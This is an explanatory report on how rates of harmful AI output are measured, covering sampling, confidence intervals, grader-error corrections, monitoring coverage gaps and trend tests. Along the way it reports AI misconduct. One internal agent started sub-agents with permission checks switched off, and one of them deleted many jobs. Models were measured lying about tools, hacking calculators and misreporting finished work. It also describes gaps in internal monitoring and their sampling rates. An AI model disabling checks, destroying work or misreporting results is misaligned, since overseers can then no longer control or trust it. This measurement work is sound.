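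The violation rate also depends on what counts as a view. Since 24 August 2026, YouTube has counted a view from a video's first frame, including when the video starts playing because someone's cursor passes over it (YouTube, 2026). Suppose that under the old definition there were 1 billion views, of which 900,000 were of violating videos, a rate of 0.09%. The new definition adds 500 million very short views, including 150,000 of violating videos. The rate falls to 0.07%, although people saw the same amount of violating material. YouTube did not mention the violative view rate in its announcement. When the company changed how it counted views of Shorts, its short videos, in March 2025, Google said that its transparency figures would keep using the old method.

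K also depends on definitions. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, a log of revisions to the figures, records that stricter rules on online gambling in early 2025 slightly raised the rate.

For chatbots, the number of turns roughly measures exposure, because usually only one person reads each reply. The exceptions are replies that people use elsewhere. If a fraudster sends a fake bank email written by a model to 50,000 people, it still counts as one violating reply from one user.

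### Which conversations go into the sample

The simplest way to draw a random sample is uniform sampling, in which every unit has the same chance of selection. The sample's makeup depends on whether that unit is a turn or a conversation. Suppose a service has 90 short conversations of 2 turns and 10 long ones of 100 turns. If staff pick turns uniformly, about 85% of the sample will come from the long conversations, compared with only about 10% if they pick conversations uniformly and then one turn from each.

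Suppose also that the model breaks a rule in 1% of turns in long conversations and 0.1% of turns in short ones. The first method then gives a rate of about 0.86%, and the second gives 0.19%. Both rates are valid, but only the first is the share of all replies that break a rule. Williams and colleagues sample user turns uniformly when they collect past conversations for their forecasts.

A company cannot calculate its violation rate from only the conversations its safety systems have flagged, even if reviewers have read many of them. Suppose a classifier flags 10,000 of 10 million conversations and reviewers confirm 8,000 of the flags. The classifier's precision is 80%, but the confirmed cases show only that at least 80 in 100,000 conversations contain a violation, because nobody has reviewed the other 9.99 million. If one in a thousand of those also contains a violation, the true rate is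 about 180 per 100,000.

### How precise a rare rate is

GPT-5.4's rate of 63.4 harassing replies per 100,000 turns came from about 700,000 graded replies, so K was roughly 444. Another random sample from the same two weeks would have given a slightly different number. For a measured rate p, the usual 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N)

If a company drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For harassment, the interval runs from about 57.5 to 69.3 per 100,000. For unsafe help with self-harm (a rate of 3.7), it runs from about 2.3 to 5.1. The margin is about 9% of the harassment rate but nearly 40% of the self-harm rate, even though N is the same for both.

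The difference comes from K, the number of violations the graders find. When violations are rare, the margin of error as a share of the rate is roughly 1.96/√K, so getting it down to 10% of the rate takes about 384 violations. At the self-harm rate, OpenAI would have to grade more than 10 million replies to find that many.

The same arithmetic applies to YouTube, which uses human reviewers. With a simple uniform sample, YouTube would have had to review about 130,000 views to get its 2017 interval of 0.63% to 0.72%. Google notes that these intervals do not account for reviewers' mistakes, and the intervals above do not account for graders' mistakes either.

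The formula also assumes that each reply in the sample is drawn independently. Suppose staff grade all 50 replies in each of 2,000 conversations, which gives an N of 100,000. If one conversation turns abusive at the tenth reply and stays that way, it contributes about 40 violations. The sample is much less informative than 100,000 replies from 100,000 different conversations. OpenAI avoids this problem within conversations by grading only the last reply in each.

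#### When the sample contains no violations

If K is zero, the formula gives an interval of 0 ± 0, which wrongly implies that the company can be certain violations never happen. A better method is to find the true rate, p, at which a sample with no violations would have only a 5% chance of occurring. The chance that N replies contain no violation is (1 − p)^N, and setting this to 5% gives a p of about 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If graders find no violations in 100,000 replies, the company can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3 per 100,000.

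Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, had OpenAI models write new replies to about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats. They note that a behaviour with a true rate of about 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in that many replies.

| True rate per 100,000 | Chance that 100,000 replies contain none |
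|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% |
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 3 | 5% |

A company that finds no violations in a sample of 100,000 replies may still have a considerable problem. If 1 in 100,000 replies were a violation, a service that gives 100 million replies a day would produce 1,000 violations daily, and more than a third of random samples of 100,000 replies would contain none of them.

A single violation also leaves the rate very uncertain. If there is one violation in 100,000 replies, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.025 to 5.6 violations per 100,000, so the upper limit is more than 200 times the lower one.

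#### Adding half a violation

A rate of zero also causes trouble in later calculations. If graders find no violations in 100,000 replies one week and four in 100,000 the next, the second rate divided by the first is infinite. Williams and colleagues handle this with Jeffreys smoothing, which replaces K/N with

(K + ½)/(N + 1)

This amounts to adding half a violating reply and half a harmless one to the sample. The formula comes from Bayesian statistics, where you start with a probability distribution over possible rates and update it with the data. The smoothed rate is the average of the updated distribution when the starting distribution is a standard one that Jeffreys proposed.

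For zero violations in 100,000 replies, the smoothed rate is 0.5/100,001, or about 0.5 per 100,000. For one violation, it is about 1.5 per 100,000. For GPT-5.4's 444 harassing replies in 700,000, smoothing raises the rate from 63.4 to 63.5 per 100,000, so the adjustment makes almost no difference when there are many violations.

Smoothing can make a large difference when counts are very small. In the example of the two weeks, the smoothed rates are 0.5 and 4.5, so violations appear to have become nine times as common. Laplace smoothing, which adds one violating reply and one harmless one, gives 1 and 5, a fivefold rise. Because the same data produce both multiples, neither deserves much weight. The smoothed rate of 0.5 is a best guess, not an upper limit, so a company that found no violations should still report the upper limit of 3 per 100,000.

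### Harms too rare for a uniform sample

Some harms are so serious that a company needs to know about them even if they occur only once in 10 million conversations. By the rule of three, a uniform sample would need about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of containing at least one such harm.

Stratified sampling reduces the work. The company divides its conversations into groups, or strata, by how likely they are to contain the harm, samples the riskier groups more heavily, and then corrects for the uneven sampling. Williams and colleagues suggest this for future versions of their method.

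Suppose a cheap classifier divides 10 million conversations into 100,000 that look risky and 9.9 million that don't. Graders read 50,000 from each group.

| Group | Conversations | Graded | Violations found | Conversations each graded one represents | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks risky | 100,000 | 50,000 | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| Everything else | 9,900,000 | 50,000 | 1 | 198 | 198 |
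| Total | 10,000,000 | 100,000 | 101 | | 398 |

The graders read half of the conversations in the risky group and one in 198 of the rest, and found 101 violations in the 100,000 they read. Multiplying each violation by the number of conversations it represents gives 398 in 10 million, or about 4 per 100,000. Without this correction, the rate would be 101 per 100,000, about 25 times as high.

The classifier's mistakes make the estimate less precise, but they don't bias it as long as staff also sample the conversations it labeled safe. In this example, half of the estimated violations come from a single conversation. If the graders had not drawn it, the estimate would have been 2 per 100,000 instead of 4, although by the rule of three the safe-looking group could still have contained nearly 600 violations. The method works best when the classifier puts almost all the harm in the risky group,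 which requires some idea beforehand of what the harm looks like.

### Counts without a denominator

Many published safety figures give the number of violations (K) without the total they were counted from (N). Google's *Transparency Center* reports that YouTube removed more than 20.7 million videos in the second half of 2025. Like a count of bans, this number can rise because detection has improved or because people uploaded more videos of every kind.

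AdExchanger's *The amount of hate speech Facebook found on its platform doubled* reports that, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the number of hate speech posts the company found on Instagram rose from about 808,000 in one quarter to 3.3 million in the next. Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice president of integrity, attributed the increase largely to better automated detection rather than to more hate speech.

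A percentage can mislead in the same way when N includes only the violations the company found. Facebook also said that its software had proactively caught 95% of the hate speech it took down that quarter. If users post 1,000 hateful messages and the company removes 100, of which its software found 95, the figure is 95% even though 900 of the messages are still up.

The number of banned accounts is a poor measure of misuse because one account can contain a single violation or a huge number. The Anthropic customer whose account produced more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse would add one to the count, as would someone banned for a single request. A person who opens ten more accounts after being banned could add another ten.

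Case studies are even weaker evidence of frequency, because investigators choose them. Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 describes individual cases of misuse, which the company says are not typical. If such a report contained six cases of fraud and two of malware, that would not mean fraud was three times as common. Case studies are much more useful for learning how an attack worked, which a rate cannot show.

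The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI systems, covers many companies but has no denominator either. Researchers at MIT chart its totals in their AI Incident Tracker and warn of sampling bias. An event can enter the database only if someone notices it, connects it to AI and makes it public. A person who loses money to a scam may never learn that a chatbot wrote the messages, while a chatbot's embarrassing reply to a journalist is likely to make the news.

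Growth in use also makes incident totals harder to interpret. ChatGPT went from more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025 to more than 900 million in February 2026, an increase of roughly 12%. If reported incidents involving ChatGPT had risen by 10% over those months, there would have been slightly fewer per user. Calculating a true incident rate would also require knowing what share of harmful events are reported, which no one has reliably estimated.

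## Why the measured rate can differ from the true one

Grading more conversations reduces the sampling error in a violation rate, but it does not reduce the errors caused by graders mislabeling some conversations or by some traffic never reaching a grader.

### When most flags are false

Suppose a grader reads a million conversations, 1,000 of which are truly harmful. Its recall is 78% and its false-positive rate is 1%, the figures Anthropic reports for Claude's self-assessment.

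| | Truly harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 780 | 9,990 | 10,770 |
| Not flagged | 220 | 989,010 | 989,230 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The grader flags 1.08% of the conversations, almost eleven times the true rate of 0.1%, and only about 7% of its flags are correct. The cause is what statisticians call the base-rate problem. The grader labels 99% of the harmless conversations correctly, but there are 999 of them for every harmful one, so a 1% error rate produces far more false flags than true ones.

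For a more common violation, the same grader would produce a measured rate that is too low rather than too high. If 100,000 of the million conversations were harmful, it would flag 78,000 of them and 9,000 harmless ones. The measured rate would be 8.7% when the true rate was 10%, and 90% of the flags would be correct. At a true rate of about 4.3%, the missed violations and false flags cancel out. So a reader can't tell from the grader's accuracy alone whether the published rate is too high or too low.

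False flags can also hide a real change. If the number of harmful conversations doubled from 1,000 to 2,000, flags would rise by only 7%, from 10,770 to 11,540.

*Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) shows how large the effect can be. The researchers used language models to look for signs of vulnerability in 2,977 incident logs from UK police, then adjusted the results for the models' known errors.

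| Sign of vulnerability | Rate from the model's labels | Adjusted rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental ill health | 29.4% | 22.9% | 19.4–26.7% |
| Alcohol dependence | 11.9% | 8.2% | 6.3–10.3% |
| Homelessness | 9.7% | 2.9% | 2.1–4.0% |

The adjustment lowered the rate for mental ill health by about a fifth and the rate for homelessness, the rarest of the three, by 70%. The base-rate problem would produce this pattern, but the models may also have been worse at recognising homelessness.

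A grader that misses most violations makes the measured rate too low. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an automated judge of conversations with AI agents that carry out transactions, and estimates its recall at about 20%. If such a judge reported defects in 10% of conversation turns, the true share would be between 29% and 56%. The paper treats this range as a rough illustration, because it measured recall over patterns of failure rather than single turns. In one case the judge reported no defects, and without human labels that result could not set an upper limit on the true rate. The rule of three, which gives an upper limit for a sample with no violations, works only if the grader would have recognised a violation.

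### Correcting for known errors

If a company knows how often its grader makes each kind of mistake, it can estimate the true violation rate from the flagged rate. Rogan and Gladen published the standard method in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models used as graders.

Let t be the true rate, p the share of conversations flagged, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. Flags come from harmful conversations that the grader caught and harmless ones that it got wrong, so

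p = r × t + f × (1 − t)

Collecting the terms that contain t gives

p = f + (r − f) × t

and solving for t gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

t = (p − f) / (r − f)

In the example, p is 1.077%, f is 1% and r is 78%. The correction gives 0.077/77, which is 0.1%, the true rate.

The answer is exact only because the example gives exact error rates. A company has to estimate both rates, and a small error in one of them can change the corrected rate a lot.

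| Assumed false-positive rate | Assumed recall | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 78% | 0.10% |
| 1.0% | 70% | 0.11% |
| 0.9% | 78% | 0.23% |
| 1.1% | 78% | −0.03% |

An error of eight percentage points in the recall hardly changes the estimated violation rate, but an error of a tenth of a point in the false-positive rate either more than doubles the estimate or makes it negative, which is impossible for a rate. This is because the share of items flagged, p, and the false-positive rate, f, are nearly equal when violations are rare, so a small error in f can be larger than the difference between them.

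*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction also becomes unstable when its denominator, r − f, is small, that is, when the grader flags harmful conversations only slightly more often than harmless ones. With a recall of 20% and a false-positive rate of 10%, dividing by 0.1 multiplies any error in the flagged rate by ten.

#### How many labels it takes

To estimate r and f, people label a calibration set, a collection of conversations that the grader has also labelled. If it contains 10,000 harmless conversations, the estimate of a 1% false-positive rate will usually fall between 0.8% and 1.2%. The corrected rate could then be anything from below zero to about 0.35%. Estimating the corrected rate to within half the true rate would take roughly 250,000 harmless conversations. But people who read 250,000 randomly chosen conversations would find about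 250 harmful ones, enough to estimate the rate to within about 12% of its true value without the grader.

Real calibration sets are small. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), researchers used a language model to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. The model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and correctly rejected 91 of 94 others. Its false-positive rate of 3.2% rests on three mistakes, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 9%. The researchers carried this uncertainty into their results by recalculating the correction 10,000 times with randomly varied error rates. That is sensible when the thing being counted is common, but for a violation that occurs once in a thousand conversations, the resulting range would be too wide to be useful.

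*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) had 48 calibration items for each condition it compared and concludes that they could not support a precise corrected figure. Its calculation also accounts for uncertainty in the grader's recall, even when the measured recall is perfect. If a grader catches all 20 known violations in a calibration set, its measured recall is 100%, but a grader with a true recall of 86% would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 20.

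*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) combines the Rogan–Gladen correction with a confidence interval and a method for choosing calibration items that narrows the interval. For rare violations, the arithmetic above suggests devoting most of the labelling effort to harmless conversations, since false positives are the main source of error.

The correction assumes that the grader makes mistakes equally often on the calibration set and on the traffic being measured. More labels do not help if they come from conversations unlike that traffic. A company that calibrated its grader on English conversations would be guessing if it corrected a rate for Hindi ones. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* had this problem on a small scale, because its calibration set contained no pairs in which both comments came from people. The researchers call the assumption that the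 error rates carried over plausible but untested.

#### What this means for OpenAI's rates

Williams and colleagues say OpenAI's production rates come from graders that the company has validated but that may be imperfect. The rates are not corrected for grading errors, but they do limit how high the false-positive rate can be. GPT-5.4's rate for unsafe help with self-harm is 3.7 per 100,000 replies. Even if every flag were false, the false-positive rate would be only about 0.004%, roughly 270 times lower than the 1% in the example.

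A ceiling this low rules out an elevenfold error like the one above, but the error could still be substantial. If the self-harm grader wrongly flagged 2 of every 100,000 harmless replies and caught 80% of the unsafe ones, the true rate would be 2.1 per 100,000. If it never flagged a harmless reply but missed half of the unsafe ones, the true rate would be 7.4 per 100,000. A reader would need the grader's recall and false-positive rate in production to choose between these figures.

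### Better ways to use a second opinion

The most direct way to reduce false flags is to have a stricter grader reread only the flagged conversations. The example has 10,770 of these, few enough for the company to use a slower and more capable model, or a longer prompt. If the second grader keeps 95% of the true flags and 2% of the false ones, 741 true flags and about 200 false ones remain, and precision rises from 7% to 79%. The Rogan–Gladen correction also becomes usable, because the two graders' combined false-positive rate is 0.02%, and an error of a tenth in estimating that rate changes the corrected violation rate by only about 3%.

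Anthropic does something similar when it monitors its own staff's use of Claude. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a further stage of software filters out false positives and passes about 50 agent runs a week to researchers, who read them. This works best if the two stages make different mistakes. If both misclassify a thriller writer's fictional threats as real, the second stage will not correct the first's error. The second stage also cannot catch violations that the first did not flag.

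Reviewers can instead check a random sample of the flagged conversations. If they read 2,000 of the 10,770, they should find about 145 harmful ones. This estimates the number of true flags to within about 16%, with less than a hundredth of the labelling that the Rogan–Gladen correction required. The 780 or so true flags give a minimum rate of 0.078%. Dividing that rate by the recall gives the full 0.1%, and as the table showed, a moderate error in recall changes the estimate only a little.

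Estimating recall takes the most work, because a reviewer has to look for violations among the conversations that the grader passed as harmless. In the example, 220 of the 989,230 unflagged conversations are harmful, so a reviewer reading at random would find about one in every 4,500.

#### Prediction-powered inference

A newer method, prediction-powered inference, starts from human labels and uses the grader to improve on them. People label a random sample of the traffic, and the grader labels both the sample and everything else. The version described in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, called PPI++, calculates

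estimated rate = human rate in the sample + λ × (flagged rate in all traffic − flagged rate in the sample)

The weight λ depends on how closely the grader's labels match the human ones. Suppose people label 50,000 of the million conversations, and by chance the sample contains 60 harmful ones instead of the expected 50. Their labels give a rate of 0.12%. The two-stage grader flags 0.11% of the sample but only 0.094% of all traffic, which suggests that the sample has an unusually high share of harmful conversations. With a λ of 0.8, which is about right for this grader, the estimate falls to 0.107%, much closer to the true 0.1%.

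How much this method helps depends on the grader. The two-stage grader improves the estimate as much as having about 2.4 times as many human labels would. The original grader, with its 1% false-positive rate, helps only as much as about 6% more labels, because its flags are only weakly related to which conversations are harmful. It doesn't make the estimate worse, because the method then sets λ close to zero and relies on the human labels.

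With the Rogan–Gladen correction, a company can in principle measure a grader's error rates once and reuse them for several models, as long as the grader judges every model's replies equally well. PPI++ needs new human labels for each model, which makes it more expensive at every release but avoids relying on an old calibration set that may not include the subtler ways a new model breaks the rules.

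*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* describes a case in which prediction-powered inference adds nothing. A language model had already supplied reference labels for all 300 items of interest, so there were no unlabelled items left to learn from. The researchers had a separate audit of 288 items, but using it would have meant once again assuming that error rates carry over from one set to another.

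### When the reference is another model

All of these methods treat the reference labels as correct, but in Anthropic's tests of self-assessment the labels came from a stronger classifier, which can also make mistakes.

If the classifier finds 800 of 1,000 truly harmful conversations and Claude flags 78% of those, Claude has caught 624. The test doesn't cover the other 200. Claude's true recall would be 82% if it caught all of them and 62% if it caught none. The lower end seems more likely, because a conversation that fools a strong model will often fool a weaker one.

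The same test can make a grader look worse than it is. If the classifier flagged a harmless conversation by mistake and Claude correctly doesn't flag it, Claude's measured recall falls. If Claude finds a real violation that the classifier missed, the test counts it as a false positive.

Agreement between two models is therefore weak evidence that either is right. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* used two language models as raters, and they found similar differences in three comparisons: 2.3 points from both models in the first, 7.0 and 10.7 in the second, and −16.7 and −19.0 in the third. The paper then considers errors of up to five points in each underlying rate. Each difference could then be wrong by up to ten points, and only the third would be sure to keep its sign.

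Reviewers can find out with little effort which of two models is more often right by reading only the conversations on which the models disagree. This cannot reveal violations that both models missed, so reviewers also have to read a random sample of unflagged conversations.

### What OpenAI's rates leave out

Even if graders make no mistakes, the measured rate can differ from the true one because of coverage, which is the share and kinds of traffic that a company can monitor. Suppose a company can monitor 70% of its assistant turns and finds 60 violations per 100,000 in them. If the rate in the other 30% is 160 per 100,000, the true overall rate is 90. Grading more of the turns it can monitor would make the estimate of 60 more precise but no closer to 90.

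Williams and colleagues say their estimates best represent the filtered part of ChatGPT traffic they could use. They give no production rates for most of what they left out, so the directions in this table are judgements about who uses each service and for what.

| Excluded from the rates | Probable effect on the published rates | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary chats | Too low for disallowed content | People may choose them for requests they do not want on record |
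| Users who opted out of data use | Unclear, perhaps too low | The group includes people with something to hide, but also lawyers and doctors protecting clients |
| Conversations with attached files | Too low for fabricated facts and false claims of finished work | The model can misreport what a document contains or claim to have read all of it |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Too high for sexual content and harassment | Most people behave more carefully on an employer's account |
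| API | Unclear, perhaps too low | Traffic ranges from sorting invoices to companion chatbots, and a single customer can produce a huge number of violations |
| Codex | Too high for abusive content, too low for false claims about work | Coding agents receive few abusive requests but have many chances to misreport what they did |
| OpenAI employees | Probably small | Staff often provoke failures on purpose, so including them would distort the rate for ordinary users |

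The rates also cover only the "Thinking" versions of the GPT-5-series models, which write out reasoning before they answer. Measurement of GPT-5.4 began seven days after release, so it missed the period when people are probably most eager to test what a new model will refuse.

Excluding even a small group can make the measured rate noticeably too low if that group's rate is high. If temporary chats made up 5% of the combined traffic and had five times the measured rate of harassment, including them would raise GPT-5.4's figure from 63.4 to about 76 per 100,000. Exclusion may also raise the measured rate for some categories and lower it for others, as with Codex, so no single adjustment could correct all 20 rates.

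OpenAI has studied some of the missing traffic separately. Williams and colleagues examined about 120,000 Codex runs by the company's own employees, chosen from runs where the researchers had a complete copy of the code. But employees at an AI company are unusual programmers, and runs with a complete copy of the code may be simpler than the rest.

### Customers whose data nobody keeps

Many businesses do not want an AI provider to store their conversations. Under zero data retention, the provider analyses prompts and responses and then discards them, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. A classifier can still check each request as it arrives, but staff cannot draw a random sample later, regrade old conversations under a new rule, or link requests made on different days.

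The last limitation is serious because a harmful project can consist of requests that look harmless. An attacker might ask an agent to list the machines on a network, then to fix a login script, and a day later to compress a folder of files. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites a real operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent assigned attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

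Anthropic's first response, from 9 June 2026, was to let organisations with zero data retention use Claude Fable 5 only if Anthropic kept their data for 30 days. Consumer plans didn't change because Anthropic already stored those conversations. Anthropic deletes the organisations' data after 30 days unless its automated systems have flagged the data or the law requires the company to keep it.

Customers objected that the new rule made it hard to use the most capable models with sensitive information, according to *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026). On 1 September Anthropic announced a replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and opened a public beta in November. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention, so for some months Anthropic accepted the gap in coverage that the June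 rule was meant to close.

#### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

The conversations sit in cloud storage that the customer controls, such as an Amazon S3 account. The customer encrypts them with its own keys, sets the access rules and logs who opened what. According to Pogorelec, neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy after the transfer, and neither may use the data to train models or classifiers.

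Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes automated systems that examine a rolling window of recent stored conversations. They look for signs of serious misuse across sessions and accounts, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and the use of stolen login details. They can also detect an agent that goes beyond its user's wishes, for example by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database.

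When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a Safety Case. The customer's security team can collect the case from its own storage or through an API and add it to its existing system for security alerts. The case contains no prompts or responses, so an investigator who wants to know what was said has to look up the conversations in the customer's records.

On Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud company runs the monitoring and keeps the data within its systems. No employee of Anthropic or the cloud company may read the conversations. Banks and law firms asked to have their own staff do the human review because rules restrict who may see material such as privileged legal documents.

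The system restores much of the coverage that zero data retention removes, but it makes the error rates harder to measure. Reviewers normally check whether flags are correct by reading them, but here only the customer can do that, so Anthropic could learn the precision of its flags only if customers reported what they found. Customers will also have to deal with the false alarms. At the 7% precision in the earlier example, a security team would see about 13 for every real case, though a system that looks only for serious misuse over many requests may do much better.

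Sending the flag to the customer makes sense when the customer is the victim, for example when someone steals its credentials, but less so when the customer itself is misusing the model, because the warning then goes to the wrongdoer. Anthropic offers the system only to eligible organisations, which should exclude the most obvious cases of such misuse.

OpenAI announced a comparable system, Private Safety Processing, in August 2026. The Stack reports that it also lets customers store the data on their own infrastructure.

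### Gaps that a company does not know about

A company can describe the traffic it has chosen to exclude, but it may also have gaps it does not know about. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic disclosed one such gap. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to stop Claude from helping anyone make a biological weapon did not run on traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. The Next Web reports that the gap covered roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic admits that many vendors could not have screened out even relatively unsophisticated attackers.

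Because the logging of flags was also switched off, a dashboard would have shown zero flags from these platforms for eleven months, just as it would have if there had been no misuse. In its previous risk report, from February 2026, Anthropic had not considered the platforms as a source of risk. It has since raised its assessment of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low".

When Anthropic later searched the stored transcripts with Claude Sonnet 5, staff read 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts and the 62 that needed explaining. They found no clear misuse, but a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. These checks help show how many of Sonnet 5's flags were correct. To estimate what it missed, people would also have had to read transcripts it had not flagged. Anthropic's strongest argument that there was little harm is that most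 of the conversations were short, and serious help with a weapon would probably take weeks of sustained work. This argument does not depend on the grader.

The company concluded that other gaps of this kind are more likely than it had thought. That seems right, since staff found this one only after eleven months.

#### Sampling inside Anthropic

Anthropic also monitors how its own staff and systems use Claude, but it checks some kinds of use far more thoroughly than others. ai.rud.is lists the sampling rates:

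| Internal traffic | Share checked |
|---|---|
| Replies with extended reasoning from common agent software | 100% |
| Other replies with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% |
| Tool calls with significant effects, from common coding agents | 25% |
| Other API traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently |

A 0.2% sample can be good enough for estimating how common a frequent behaviour is, but it is likely to miss any particular event. If each call is sampled independently, a single harmful call has a 1 in 500 chance of being included, and the chance of including at least one of ten harmful calls is about 2%. According to ai.rud.is, all the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2%.

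Anthropic did not monitor some internal AI use. In one case, an employee whose use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. People noticed because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. An incident that broke nothing would probably have gone unnoticed, so the incidents discovered in unmonitored use are likely to be the destructive ones.

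Outside testing can find some of these gaps. A staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has since fixed. But the public mostly depends on what a company chooses to publish. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi found the August report somewhat reassuring, on the assumption that Anthropic had not left out the worst problems.

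### Models on users' own machines

The maker of an open-weight model cannot monitor the copies that people run on their own computers, whatever sampling method or privacy arrangement it uses. Anyone running the model can also retrain it to remove its refusals, so test results for the original version may not apply to the one in use.

Unmonitored use of local models can affect how people interpret the violation rates of companies that do monitor. If a provider bans a group of fraudsters and they switch to a local model, the provider's count of violating requests falls while the fraud continues. People whom a monitored service has refused or banned have the most reason to switch, so the rate of harmful requests may well be higher on local models than on ChatGPT or Claude, but nobody has the logs to check.

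## Telling a trend from noise

OpenAI's production rates cover four models over about seven months, long enough to ask whether violations are becoming more common. Williams and colleagues give these rates per 100,000 assistant turns:

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling period | 7 Aug–11 Nov 2025 | 12 Nov–9 Dec 2025 | 11 Dec 2025–31 Jan 2026 | 12–26 Mar 2026 |
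| Conversations, roughly | 200,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 700,000 |
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| Violence | 7.7 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 2.4 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 12.3 |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Extremism | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |

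Six of these eight categories were more common in GPT-5.4 than in GPT-5. A ninth, violent wrongdoing, fell from 35.2 to 15.9 flags per 100,000 turns. The combined rate for all nine rose from about 195 to 274, and sexual content accounts for half of the increase.

Only the rates for non-violent wrongdoing and self-harm fell at every step, and the fall in self-harm may be due to chance, since it is based on roughly 10 flags for each of the first three models. Four numbers in random order fall at every step one time in 24, so a table with nine rows has about a one in three chance of having at least one row that does so, even if the underlying rates haven't changed.

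For the remaining categories, Williams and colleagues give rates only for the last two models, and some of these moved much further:

| Category | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 35.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Misrepresenting work completion | 256.0 | 259.1 |
| Confirmation hacking | 45.0 | 17.6 |
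| Evaluation awareness | 10.3 | 2.2 |

Lying about tools more than tripled, while needless requests for confirmation fell by over half. Calculator hacking fell to 11.0 and then rose again. It was the most common misaligned behaviour in GPT-5.1, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), so someone who saw only the drop might have thought the problem was nearly solved.

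Clerical mistakes can also create an apparent trend. When the team registered its predictions for GPT-5.4, it entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. With the wrong figure, fabrication would seem to have quadrupled between the two models, when it actually rose by a fifth.

### Is the difference larger than chance?

To judge whether the difference between two rates is too large for chance, divide it by the typical size of a chance difference:

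z = (p₂ − p₁) / √(p × (1/N₁ + 1/N₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of replies, and p is the rate in both samples combined. If the true rate has not changed, z falls between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time. This version of the formula works for rare violations.

The rate for hate rose from 17.8 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 to 39.0 for GPT-5.4. That is about 36 flags in a sample of 200,000 and 273 in a sample of 700,000. The difference is 21.2 per 100,000, which is 4.5 times the typical chance difference of 4.7 (z = 4.5). Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 100,000 comparisons.

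The harassment rate rose from 56.0 to 63.4, with about 112 flags in the first period and 444 in the second. The rise of 7.4 is 1.2 times the typical chance difference of 6.3 (z = 1.2), and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. Harassment may still have changed, since the 95% interval runs from a fall of about 8% to a rise of about 34%.

All these counts are approximate, because Williams and colleagues publish rates and rounded sample sizes, and those sizes may not apply to every rate. One flag in 200,000 replies is a rate of 0.5 per 100,000, so GPT-5's rate of 0.1 for extremism must come from a larger sample or a different calculation. The conclusion about harassment would be the same even if GPT-5.2's sample had also contained 700,000 replies, because z would be 1.8, still within the usual limits.

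OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied that model's release, contains a similar check for ratios. OpenAI plots it as a funnel that narrows as the number of violations grows. If two samples contain k₁ and k₂ violations and the true rates are equal, the larger measured rate will be less than

e^(1.645 × √(1/k₁ + 1/k₂))

times the smaller one about 90% of the time. OpenAI uses the funnel to compare simulated rates with real ones, but the arithmetic also works for two models.

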